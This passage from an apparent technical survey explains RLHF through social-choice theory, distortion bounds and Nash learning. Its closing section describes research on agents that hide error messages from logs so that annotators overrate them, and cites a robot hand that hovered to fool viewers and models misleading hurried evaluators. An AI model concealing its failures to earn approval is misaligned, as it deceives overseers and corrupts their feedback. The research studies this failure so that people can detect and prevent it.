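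### One annotator per comparison

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that training works so well in practice, despite violating basic voting principles, because developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of others it beat. The paper proves that if exactly one annotator judges each pair, the fit gives first place to any response that beat all the others. If the recorded choices also form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it.

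Xiao and colleagues argue that real data often meet this condition because of how labeling is usually done and because a second annotator would double the cost, but they do not count the datasets that meet it. Some public datasets have just two responses per prompt. For these, the theorem implies only that the preferred response gets the higher reward. If one person ranks a whole set of responses, as InstructGPT's annotators did, the theorem implies that the fitted reward reproduces that person's ranking.

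This form of majority consistency is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" for each pair is one person. Suppose a different random annotator judges each of the example's three pairs. A majority of the population prefers A to every alternative, but A wins both of its comparisons, and so comes first, only 26% of the time. B wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the choices form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and the fit gives all three the same reward.

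The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model shares its weights across prompts. If thousands of similar prompts pose the same choice, with one annotator each, the model will tend to average the annotators' answers. This averaging brings back win rates like 51% and, with them, the Borda count.

For data with several annotators per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their votes with the majority label before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts A first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already take majority votes. However, this method counts a 51–49 split as much as a unanimous vote.

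A policy can give different answers at different times, so it doesn't have to pick a winner. Xiao and colleagues also define a criterion called group preference matching, which standard reward fitting does not meet. In this example, a policy that met it would give A 51% of the time and B 49%.

### Near-duplicate responses

The dependence on the comparison set is a particular problem with paraphrases. Suppose 70 annotators rank A, B, C and 30 rank B, C, A. A's average win rate against the other answers is 0.70 and B's is 0.65, so A comes first. Suppose we then add a paraphrase of C that annotators treat exactly like C. A's average stays at 0.70, but B beats both C and its paraphrase unanimously, so B's average rises to 0.77. B now comes first, although no annotator has changed their mind and none of them ranks C first.

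Language models generate many versions of the same answer, and the number of copies in the comparison set depends more on the sampling method than on anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response gives the two copies nearly equal rewards and barely changes the other rewards. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a repair.

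The repair weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. If C and its paraphrase split C's original weight, A ranks first again. The proof also requires preferences to vary smoothly across the space and adds a small penalty on large rewards.

The developer still has to choose the measure of distance. "Take 50 mg" and "Take 500 mg" are nearly identical as strings, but the second could be an overdose.

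### Unanimous preferences and linear rewards

When every response can have its own score, Bradley–Terry fitting respects unanimity. If everyone ranks y above z, then y beats every other response at least as often as z does, so its Borda score is higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if the developer has every annotator's complete ranking. The theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, including logistic loss.

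Suppose responses have two features, technical detail and clarity. Of 100 annotators, 73 want more detail and 27 want less. All of them want more clarity, but they care about it much less than detail, so they choose by clarity only when two responses have the same amount of detail. They compare every pair of these four responses.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
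| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | −0.03 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| S | 3 | 20 | 1.26 |

Everyone prefers Q to P, but Q has the lower fitted reward. This happens because the same 73 annotators prefer both R and S to P, even though S adds three times as much detail as R does. Under a linear reward with a positive weight on detail, S should beat P by a much wider margin than R does. The only way to lower S's predicted win rate is to give clarity a negative weight. The unanimous preference for Q over P does little to counter this, because Q and P differ by only one unit of clarity.

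The reward model can make worse errors than 0.03 when it scores new responses. It would give a response with detail 3 and no clarity a score 0.62 higher than S's, though every annotator would prefer S.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Real reward models also adjust their features during training, although Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that the failure extends to richer reward classes.

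Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes step by step. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there and chooses the one with the most majority wins. It restores unanimity by never placing a response above one that everyone prefers to it, and it matches the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. The rule was designed for complete rankings, which developers rarely have. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that also accepts partial preferences and violates these principles less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting on synthetic and real data.

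### Incentives to misreport

Voters who understand a voting rule can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the first example, the 51 annotators who rank A, B, C could claim to rank A, C, B. B's average win rate would fall from 0.745 to 0.49 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win with 0.51. One annotator among thousands has little influence, so the risk comes mainly from organized groups and datasets with few annotators.

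A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that following the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator is strategyproof and respects unanimity, assuming utilities are linear in known features. The paper also cites an approximately strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes the median.

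### Why comparisons do not determine average welfare

Perhaps the goal should be to give people the highest average reward instead of following a majority. Error rates carry information about reward gaps, but if each annotator makes only one choice, we can't recover the average gap, however many annotators we ask.

If every annotator's reward for response A is 1 higher than for response B, A wins 73% of comparisons. Now suppose this gap is 2.36 for 80% of annotators and −20 for the other 20%. The majority picks A 91% of the time and the minority essentially never does, so A again wins 0.8 × 0.91, or 73%. The average gap is 1 in the first population and −2.11 in the second, so the same data can come from a population for which A is better on average or one for which it is worse.

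More annotators would only measure the 73% more precisely. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for any link function that isn't a straight line. The logistic curve flattens out, so a person with a gap of −20 changes the win rate barely more than one with a gap of −5.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the resulting bias for linear rewards with normally distributed features. The fitted weights are a weighted average of the annotators' own weights. Each annotator counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), where p is their probability of picking the first response, so the people with the clearest preferences count least. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when an annotator is indifferent, 0.10 when their rewards for the two responses differ by 2, and 0.007 when they differ by 5.

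The model infers the size of a gap from how consistently someone chooses, so calling the average gap "welfare" also assumes that consistency reflects how much the choice matters to that person. But people can be very consistent about things that matter little to them.

### How much welfare a single reward can lose

If the average is impossible to recover exactly, we can still ask how far off a method can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each annotator's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and that annotators choose by Bradley–Terry with reward s times utility. The number s is the annotators' sharpness, which they write as β. The distortion of a training method is

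(highest average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the learned policy),

taken for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy might provide only half the average utility that was available.

Without a KL penalty, reward-based training always gives the Borda winner. The bounds depend on how much the logistic curve bends between 0 and s, which Gölz and colleagues measure by the ratio of its slope at zero to its average slope over that range:

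c(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

The distortion of reward-based training is provably at most c(s)². No method can guarantee a distortion below c(s) when there are many responses and each annotator makes one comparison.

| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | s | Any method, at least | Reward-based training, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
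| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 99.995% | 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

For large s, the distortion of reward-based training is at least about s and at most about s²/4. Nash learning, which doesn't use a reward, achieves the minimum distortion of about s/2.

More reliable annotators make the worst case worse, because only their mistakes show how strongly they feel. When s is small, the curve is almost straight and win rates are nearly proportional to average utility, so even the worst case is mild.

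The lower bound for all methods comes from a population whose choices contain no information. Suppose that s = 4.6 and that 19% of annotators have utility 1 for response A and 0 for everything else, while the other 81% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. Every comparison comes out 50–50. A has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others has 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest. The upper bound comes from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines just above and below it, which converts win rates into limits on average utility. Each use of this step loosens the bound by a factor of c(s), and the proof for Borda uses it twice.

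### Distortion with a KL penalty

The guarantee gets much worse when the policy must stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training, including DPO, can then grow exponentially with s. They limit the divergence directly and show that this is equivalent to penalizing it. Their construction looks like this at s = 4.6.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
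| Utility for 96% of annotators | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Wins against C | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

Suppose C makes up 99% of the responses that annotators compare. The fitted rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often annotators prefer each to C, and B does slightly better because 4% of annotators love it. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, although A has five times B's average utility and 70% of annotators prefer A to B.

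Without a penalty this wouldn't matter, because the policy would always give C. But suppose the reference policy splits its answers between A and B and practically never gives C. The penalty keeps the policy from moving far enough to give C, so it shifts from A toward B instead. At s = 10, the same construction can make A hundreds of times better than B on average. If developers' choices of the two responses in each pair are also correlated, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed s.

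This requires a strange combination of data and policy. In my table, the fitted rewards of A and B differ by only about 0.03, so the exponential tilt makes the policy produce B nine times as often as A only when β is about 0.01. At that β, the policy would produce C instead unless C's reference probability were below roughly e^(−260).

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this kind of mismatch causes the exponential growth. They study reward-based training that clips rewards, capping extreme values. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to s times the largest log-ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference policy. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times s, which is the best possible rate.

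Developers come close to meeting this condition if they collect comparisons on samples from their own fine-tuned model, but may not if they reuse a public dataset of other models' responses.

Some evidence suggests that losses on real preferences are milder than these worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) simulated noisy comparisons from people's ratings of coffees and of text completions, with s = 4. Distortion for the worst-off group was between 1.23 and 1.32 for methods that pooled everyone and between 1.06 and 1.09 for a method that took account of groups. None of these methods was standard reward-based training, so the figures are better evidence of how much real tastes conflict than of how well RLHF would do.

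### What a second comparison would add

Some of the missing information can be collected cheaply by asking each annotator to judge the same pair twice. This can distinguish mild agreement from a sharp split, which one judgment per person can't do. A wins 73% of the time in both of the earlier populations. If errors are independent, 39% of annotators will contradict themselves when everyone has a gap of 1, but only 13% will when 80% have a gap of 2.36 and 20% have a gap of −20.

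They still don't determine the average. Changing the minority's gap from −20 to −5 leaves both percentages the same to the nearest point, but the average gap becomes +0.89 instead of −2.11. To tell these cases apart, we would need to measure how often the minority makes mistakes, which at a gap of −5 is less than once in 100 comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions are enough when utilities are bounded. It notes that Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

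*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) adds the assumption that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per annotator is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility, because different annotators' choices between different pairs reveal the average weights. The earlier example had only two responses and no features to connect them with others, so this result doesn't contradict it. Halpern and colleagues say the result is for annotators who choose without errors. Error-free choices don't reveal how strongly a person feels, so the average must be one in which each annotator's utility scale is fixed in advance.

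Even then, one comparison per annotator can't show how unequally a response treats people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about the worse-off half would choose the first. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per annotator, or one graded comparison that also records how much better the preferred response is, identify the full distribution of annotators' weights. A developer could then optimize for the average, for equality or for any other way of weighing people's interests. Halpern and colleagues mention two more sources of information: asking annotators for the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide.

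This information is useful only if training tracks who made each choice. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound of c(s) still applies to reward-based training when each annotator makes two or more comparisons. The standard loss adds up all the choices as if each came from a different person, so it can't distinguish annotators who contradict themselves from those who don't.

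## Feedback as a game between policies, with no reward assumed

The accounts so far all give each response a single score. The game account instead uses the preference probability for each pair of responses, and its goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### Consistent annotators and an inconsistent majority

Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Each annotator is consistent, but if we pick one at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use such a cycle in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* to argue against relying on rewards.

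No reward fits these choices, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around the cycle would sum to zero, but here they sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

With an uneven mix of comparisons, the fit ranks one response first only because of the mix. Suppose half the responses that developers sample are A and a quarter each are B and C. C then has the highest average win rate, 0.54, because it beats A, the most common response. If strong optimization makes the policy give mostly C, and developers collect new comparisons from that policy, the next fit ranks B first, and the one after that ranks A first. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, the fitted reward depends on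 which responses developers compare. A model that predicts each pair's probability directly avoids this problem if it can represent the true probabilities and has enough data on every pair.

### Replacing log-odds with win rates

A first step away from rewards came from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their general objective is to maximize

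average of Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison distribution, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)) and Bradley–Terry holds, then Ψ(P) is just r(y) − r(y′), and this is the usual penalized objective. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q instead, so the policy maximizes its win rate.

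The two choices differ most when preferences are nearly certain. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so no value of β can keep the policy near the reference policy. Small datasets often show a 100% win rate when the true rate is lower. If 80% of annotators prefer a response, three comparisons will all favor it about half the time.

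DPO has this problem because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. IPO uses the loss

( log[ π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ] − log[ π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] − 1/(2β) )²,

which pulls the gap toward 1/(2β) and penalizes going further. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and annotators always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response every time, whatever β is. IPO gives it 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

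Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the two-stage method suffers less from false certainty because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. That fits Zhang, Zhou and Cai's finding that DPO's implicit reward memorized random labels while a separate reward model did not.

IPO fixes the overfitting but keeps the same voting rule. Its exact solution is the exponential tilt with each response's average win rate, or Borda score, as the reward. In the cycle, all three responses score one half when they are equally common in the comparisons, so the policy doesn't move. An exact DPO fit to balanced comparisons would also rank responses by average win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report a four-response test at β = 0.1 in which IPO favored a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favored one that beats a single rival 99% of the time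 and loses to the rest. The average win rates of these responses are 0.69 and 0.50, so an exact DPO fit to balanced comparisons would have favored the first as well. The difference probably came from the sampled comparisons or the training.

### A policy that no rival beats

IPO's opponent is fixed. Munos and colleagues let it vary, which turns training into a game. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. Nash learning looks for the policy that solves

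maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because it ties with a copy of itself. The minimax theorem guarantees that some policy achieves one half if policies can randomize. For a single prompt with no KL penalty, this solution is a maximal lottery, a concept from social choice theory that Halpern and colleagues trace to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with bringing the idea to this kind of training.

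To solve the cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. A rival that always answers A wins against B, loses to C and ties with A, so its win rate is

½a + ⅔b + ⅓c = ½ + (b − c)/6.

This is at most one half only if b ≤ c. The same limit for a rival that always answers B gives c ≤ a, and for one that always answers C it gives a ≤ b. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal, so the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time.

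Uneven cycles have less obvious solutions. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and 20% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, although A has the highest Borda score. In general, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A policy that often gave A would lose to one that gave C, and because A beats B by a large margin, giving A occasionally is enough to keep a rival policy from gaining by answering B.

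If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that response. In the earlier example where 51 annotators rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A, Nash learning gives A, while reward fitting gives B. Adding exact copies of a response also doesn't change the result of Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

With a KL penalty on both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

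π(y) = π₀(y) exp( P(y beats π)/β ) / Z.

This is the exponential tilt again, but the reward is now the response's win rate against the policy itself. In the cycle, if the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 is about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.22. The win rates differ by at most 14 percentage points. At this β, that changes the odds between two responses by less than a factor of four from the reference policy's odds, so the policy stays far from giving each response a probability of one third.

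The game can have a different solution from reward maximization even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two responses earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But annotators prefer the third response to the mixture 50.5% of the time. The second response's high reward raises the mixture's average a lot but helps its win rate less, because each win counts the same however large the difference in reward.

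### Learning the equilibrium by self-play

Training two language models against each other is expensive and often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one is enough. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A person or a preference model compares them in pairs.
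3. Each response's reward is its share of wins, and a reinforcement learning update makes the frequent winners more likely.

The convergence proof is short. Write M(q, p) for the margin of policy q over policy p, meaning its win rate minus its loss rate. Suppose the update rule is a no-regret algorithm. This means that over T rounds, its total score falls behind the best fixed policy by at most R(T), where R(T)/T goes to zero. The current policy p_t always scores M(p_t, p_t) = 0 against itself, so for any rival q,

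M(q, p₁) + … + M(q, p_T) ≤ R(T).

Dividing by T shows that q beats the average of the policies by at most R(T)/T. For standard algorithms, this bound shrinks like 1/√T.

The guarantee covers the average of all the policies, not the last one. In the cycle, leaning toward A makes training favor C, leaning toward C makes it favor B, and leaning toward B makes it favor A again, so the current policy can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Storing hundreds of language models to average them is impractical.

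Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. The current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, obtained by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. It then makes a small tilt of that mixture toward responses that beat it. Each step pulls the policy slightly toward the reference policy, which damps the circling. After T steps, the last policy satisfies

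KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( β² (T + 1) ),

where π\* is the penalized equilibrium. Getting this bound down to 0.01 takes about 800 steps at β = 1 and 80,000 at β = 0.1. The theorem also assumes exact preference probabilities and a separate adjustable probability for every response, which no language model has. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) moves closer to practice with a last-iterate guarantee for an online version of IPO whose policies have a limited set of parameters.

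### How many comparisons the game needs

Dropping the reward need not slow learning. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling also works for general preferences. The learner now fits a preference model instead of a reward and uses the equilibrium of the fitted game as its policy, but the procedure is otherwise unchanged. Regret becomes the amount the strongest rival gains against the learned policy beyond the equilibrium value. The bounds have the same rates as under Bradley–Terry, log T for regret online and 1/ε for samples offline, and the same factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. The best earlier rates for general preferences were √T and 1/ε².

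As before, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. General preferences usually require more candidates, because 100 responses have only 99 independent reward gaps but 4,950 pairs whose preferences can vary separately.

Choosing pairs well can offset much of this disadvantage. For m responses, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives an algorithm whose error after T comparisons is about √(m²/(2T)) if annotators compare random pairs, but about √(m/T) if every pair includes a response from the current policy. With 100 responses, the second method needs about a fiftieth as many comparisons. Its bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, though it shrinks only at the slower 1/√T rate.

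### The welfare guarantee

Winning comparisons is not the same as giving people high utility, but it does imply a minimum amount. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and annotators choose by Bradley–Terry with sharpness s. For two responses with utilities u and v, the first one's expected margin satisfies

2σ( s(u − v) ) − 1 ≤ (s/2) u − (2σ(s) − 1) v.

The inequality holds because the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero when u is larger, and above the straight line between its values at 0 and 1 when we swap the two responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* uses it for a proof of only a few lines. Draw u from the learned policy and v from the policy with the highest average utility, then average over annotators. The learned policy is an equilibrium, so its average margin is at least zero:

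0 ≤ (s/2) × (its average utility) − (2σ(s) − 1) × (highest average utility).

Rearranging gives a distortion of at most (s/2)/(2σ(s) − 1), which is close to s/2 when s is large. This bound equals c(s) from the voting account, the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for every rule that uses one comparison per annotator.

The proof does not depend on how developers chose the pairs or how far the policy may move, provided the best policy obeys the same KL limit. This is why Nash learning avoids the exponential distortion that reward-based training can suffer under a KL penalty. But the guarantee is still weak, since at s = 10 it is only a fifth of the available utility.

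### How often cycles occur

Swamy and colleagues say intransitive preferences often occur in practice, but they don't give a rate. They cite psychological experiments on individuals, the theory of group choice, and high disagreement between annotators. Disagreement alone does not produce a cycle, since annotators could split 60–40 on every pair and still have a clear majority ranking.

If a large group ranked three responses at random, its majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time. Annotators share many tastes, which should make cycles rarer, while longer lists of responses make them more likely. Ordinary datasets can't show how common cycles are. Many have only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. With three responses and one noisy judgment per pair, cycles appear by chance. If all three are equally good and annotators choose by coin flip, a quarter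 of the records are cyclic. Measuring real cycles would require many annotators' judgments on all three pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Defenders of the game can reply that the case for it doesn't depend on cycles among responses. Even without such cycles, reward fitting can pass over a response that beats every other, and it can misstate preferences that have a consistent order. Policies can also form cycles when responses do not. Munos and colleagues give an example with quality levels from 1 to 9, where everyone prefers the higher number. One policy gives 2, 4 or 9 at random, a second gives 1, 6 or 8, and a third gives 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second with probability 5/9, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Win rates between policies can therefore be cyclic even when everyone agrees on how to rank the responses, but the example is a poor argument for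 abandoning rewards, because a policy that always gives 9 beats all three.

### Results in practice

Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD with ordinary RLHF on text summarization, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. They varied the weight of the reference policy in the opponent's mixture.

| Weight on the reference policy | Win rate against RLHF |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
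| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Zeng and colleagues cite the 59.8% as the method's result, but it is the best of several settings, and neighboring settings gave results much closer to a tie. The uneven pattern suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that either method is superior, since the two methods relied on different learned models and the researchers did little tuning.

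The bottom row is more informative. Every trained model beat the starting model at least 94% of the time, so a policy that trains only against the starting model soon has little left to gain. The results therefore make a stronger case for training against a moving opponent than for dropping the reward.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated robot control, where it learned from fewer samples than methods with a reward model. When preferences were cyclic, self-play found the right mixture of behaviors, while the reward-based method settled on one. They programmed those preferences themselves, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can handle cycles, but not that human feedback contains many of them.

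### What a random answer means to a user

A user sees only one response drawn from the lottery. In the cycle, whichever response the policy draws, two thirds of annotators would prefer a particular alternative. Someone who asks the same question twice may also get different answers, which is harmless if they asked for a poem but not if they asked for the dose of a medicine.

Swamy and colleagues argue that randomizing is fairer. If a population is split evenly between two responses, a small error in the reward model can lead a strongly optimized policy to serve the same half every time. Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium is more stable than the result of reward maximization. Suppose the annotators who rank A, B, C make up 34% of the population and the other two groups in the cycle make up 33% each. Reward maximization without a penalty always gives A. If the extra 1% moves to the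 group that ranks B first, it always gives B. The equilibrium probabilities stay between 32% and 34% in both cases.

This contrast depends on optimizing the reward without regularization. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the tilt gives the three responses 38%, 33% and 29% of the time in the first case. The equilibrium can also be sensitive to small changes in the annotator pool. In the 51–49 example without a cycle, moving two annotators from the larger group to the smaller one switches Nash learning from always giving A to always giving B, while the Borda winner is B before and after the move.

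### What a majority leaves out

The same example shows how little a bare majority reveals about welfare. Suppose the 51 annotators value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. If nobody makes mistakes, Nash learning always gives A, whose average utility is 0.51, although B's is 0.95. Now suppose s = 10. The 51 annotators pick A over B only 73% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, and the other 49 almost never pick A. A's win rate falls to 37%, and Nash learning gives B.

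No other rule has a better worst case than Nash learning with the same data. But that is no reason to prefer it in populations like this one, where the Borda count picks B with or without mistakes.

The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. If half of users want one response and half want another, any policy that treats them all alike gives them an average of half the available utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* proposes using information about users, such as their settings and saved instructions, to give different groups different lotteries. Its algorithm achieves the bound of c(s) for every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. This method did best for the worst-off group in the simulations with coffee ratings. Developers must still decide which groups go on the list.

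## What annotators' choices can and cannot reveal

The five accounts differ on what a comparison is, but none leads to a good model if annotators misunderstand the responses they compare.

| Account | What a choice reflects | Effect of a mistake that all annotators share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The true reward of each response, plus noise | It becomes part of the fitted reward |
| Reweighting | Which of the model's existing responses people like | Training makes the overrated responses more common |
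| Verifier | A judgment simple enough to learn from limited data | The reward model learns the mistake if it is simple |
| Voting | What each annotator wants | It counts as a unanimous vote |
| Game | A preference probability, with no reward behind it | It decides which policy wins |

Random errors average out over many comparisons. Shared errors don't, and more data only makes the model more confident in them.

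### When annotators see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case in which an AI agent installs software and annotators see only the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can now stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but hiding a failure subtracts a further r.

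Suppose r = 1 and the chance of success is 50%. When the log mentions only the driver, the annotator thinks the agent probably stopped there, but assigns a 10% chance to a hidden failure. The annotator therefore estimates the log's value as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

| What the agent does next | True return | Apparent return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
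| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.7 |

The return is the total reward over all the steps. Hiding errors looks best because the installation succeeds half the time, for a return of 11, and when it fails, the log makes the return look like 0.4 when it is actually −5.

Lang and colleagues assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but based on the apparent return instead of the true one. The apparent return is the average return over everything an annotator thinks could have happened, given what they saw. If the same events always produce the same log, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return and optimizes the policy for it instead of the true return. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices. In the example, normal logging would have the higher apparent return only if the annotator gave a hidden failure a probability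 above 83%.

The paper defines two kinds of failure, neither of which requires the model to intend anything. Overestimation is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation and its apparent return are both higher than those of the policy with the highest true return. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation and its true return are both lower than that policy's.

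Training selects the policy with the highest apparent return, which is the true return plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy has a lower apparent return, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Compared with the best policy, it has a higher apparent return but a lower true return, so its overestimation must be higher (deceptive inflation) or its underestimation lower (overjustification).

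A second example shows why suspicious annotators don't solve the problem. An agent can stop or try to install NumPy, a Python library. Success is worth 5 more than stopping, and failure is worth 1 less. The default setting logs only errors. A verbose setting also logs success, but people dislike the long log, which makes success worth 1 less. With a 50% chance of success, the default setting is best, averaging 2 more than stopping, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one. But if annotators think an empty log means success only 10% of the time, they give successes under the default setting little credit, and training selects the verbose setting. If they think it means success 90% of the time, training selects stopping, because they credit the agent for an installation it never attempted.

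Something similar has happened outside toy examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Annotators watching a video sometimes rewarded it for hovering between the ball and the camera. The paper also cites experiments in which language models misled people with limited time into overrating answers and programs.

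### Recovering the true return from mistaken beliefs

If developers knew what annotators believed on seeing each log, they could look for a return function that explains the choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove exactly when this works. A change to the rewards has no effect on any choice if it leaves the expected return under the annotator's beliefs the same for every possible log. The choices determine the true return, up to an added constant, if and only if no such change alters the true return of anything that can happen.

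The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. Suppose annotators who see this log think the two cases equally likely. Raising the reward by 100 when errors are discarded and lowering it by 100 when they are not would leave every choice the same, so a learner with a perfect model of the annotators could still conclude that they strongly prefer discarding error messages. In the NumPy example, no such change exists, so the choices determine the return.

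Lang and colleagues simulated annotators in four cases where ordinary training picked the wrong action. Modeling the annotators' beliefs led to the right action in three of them. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that the choices would be ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when the return is identifiable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

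Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the proof is correct". An annotator gives each feature a fixed value and scores a response by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. The true return is identifiable if the actual feature list of every possible outcome is a weighted sum of the feature lists that annotators infer from the observations. Annotators can be wrong about every response and still satisfy this condition. If they praise a hand that is only hovering near the ball because they believe it has grasped it, their praise shows how much they value grasping. But if nothing they see makes them suspect a hidden error, their feedback can't show how much they would mind one.

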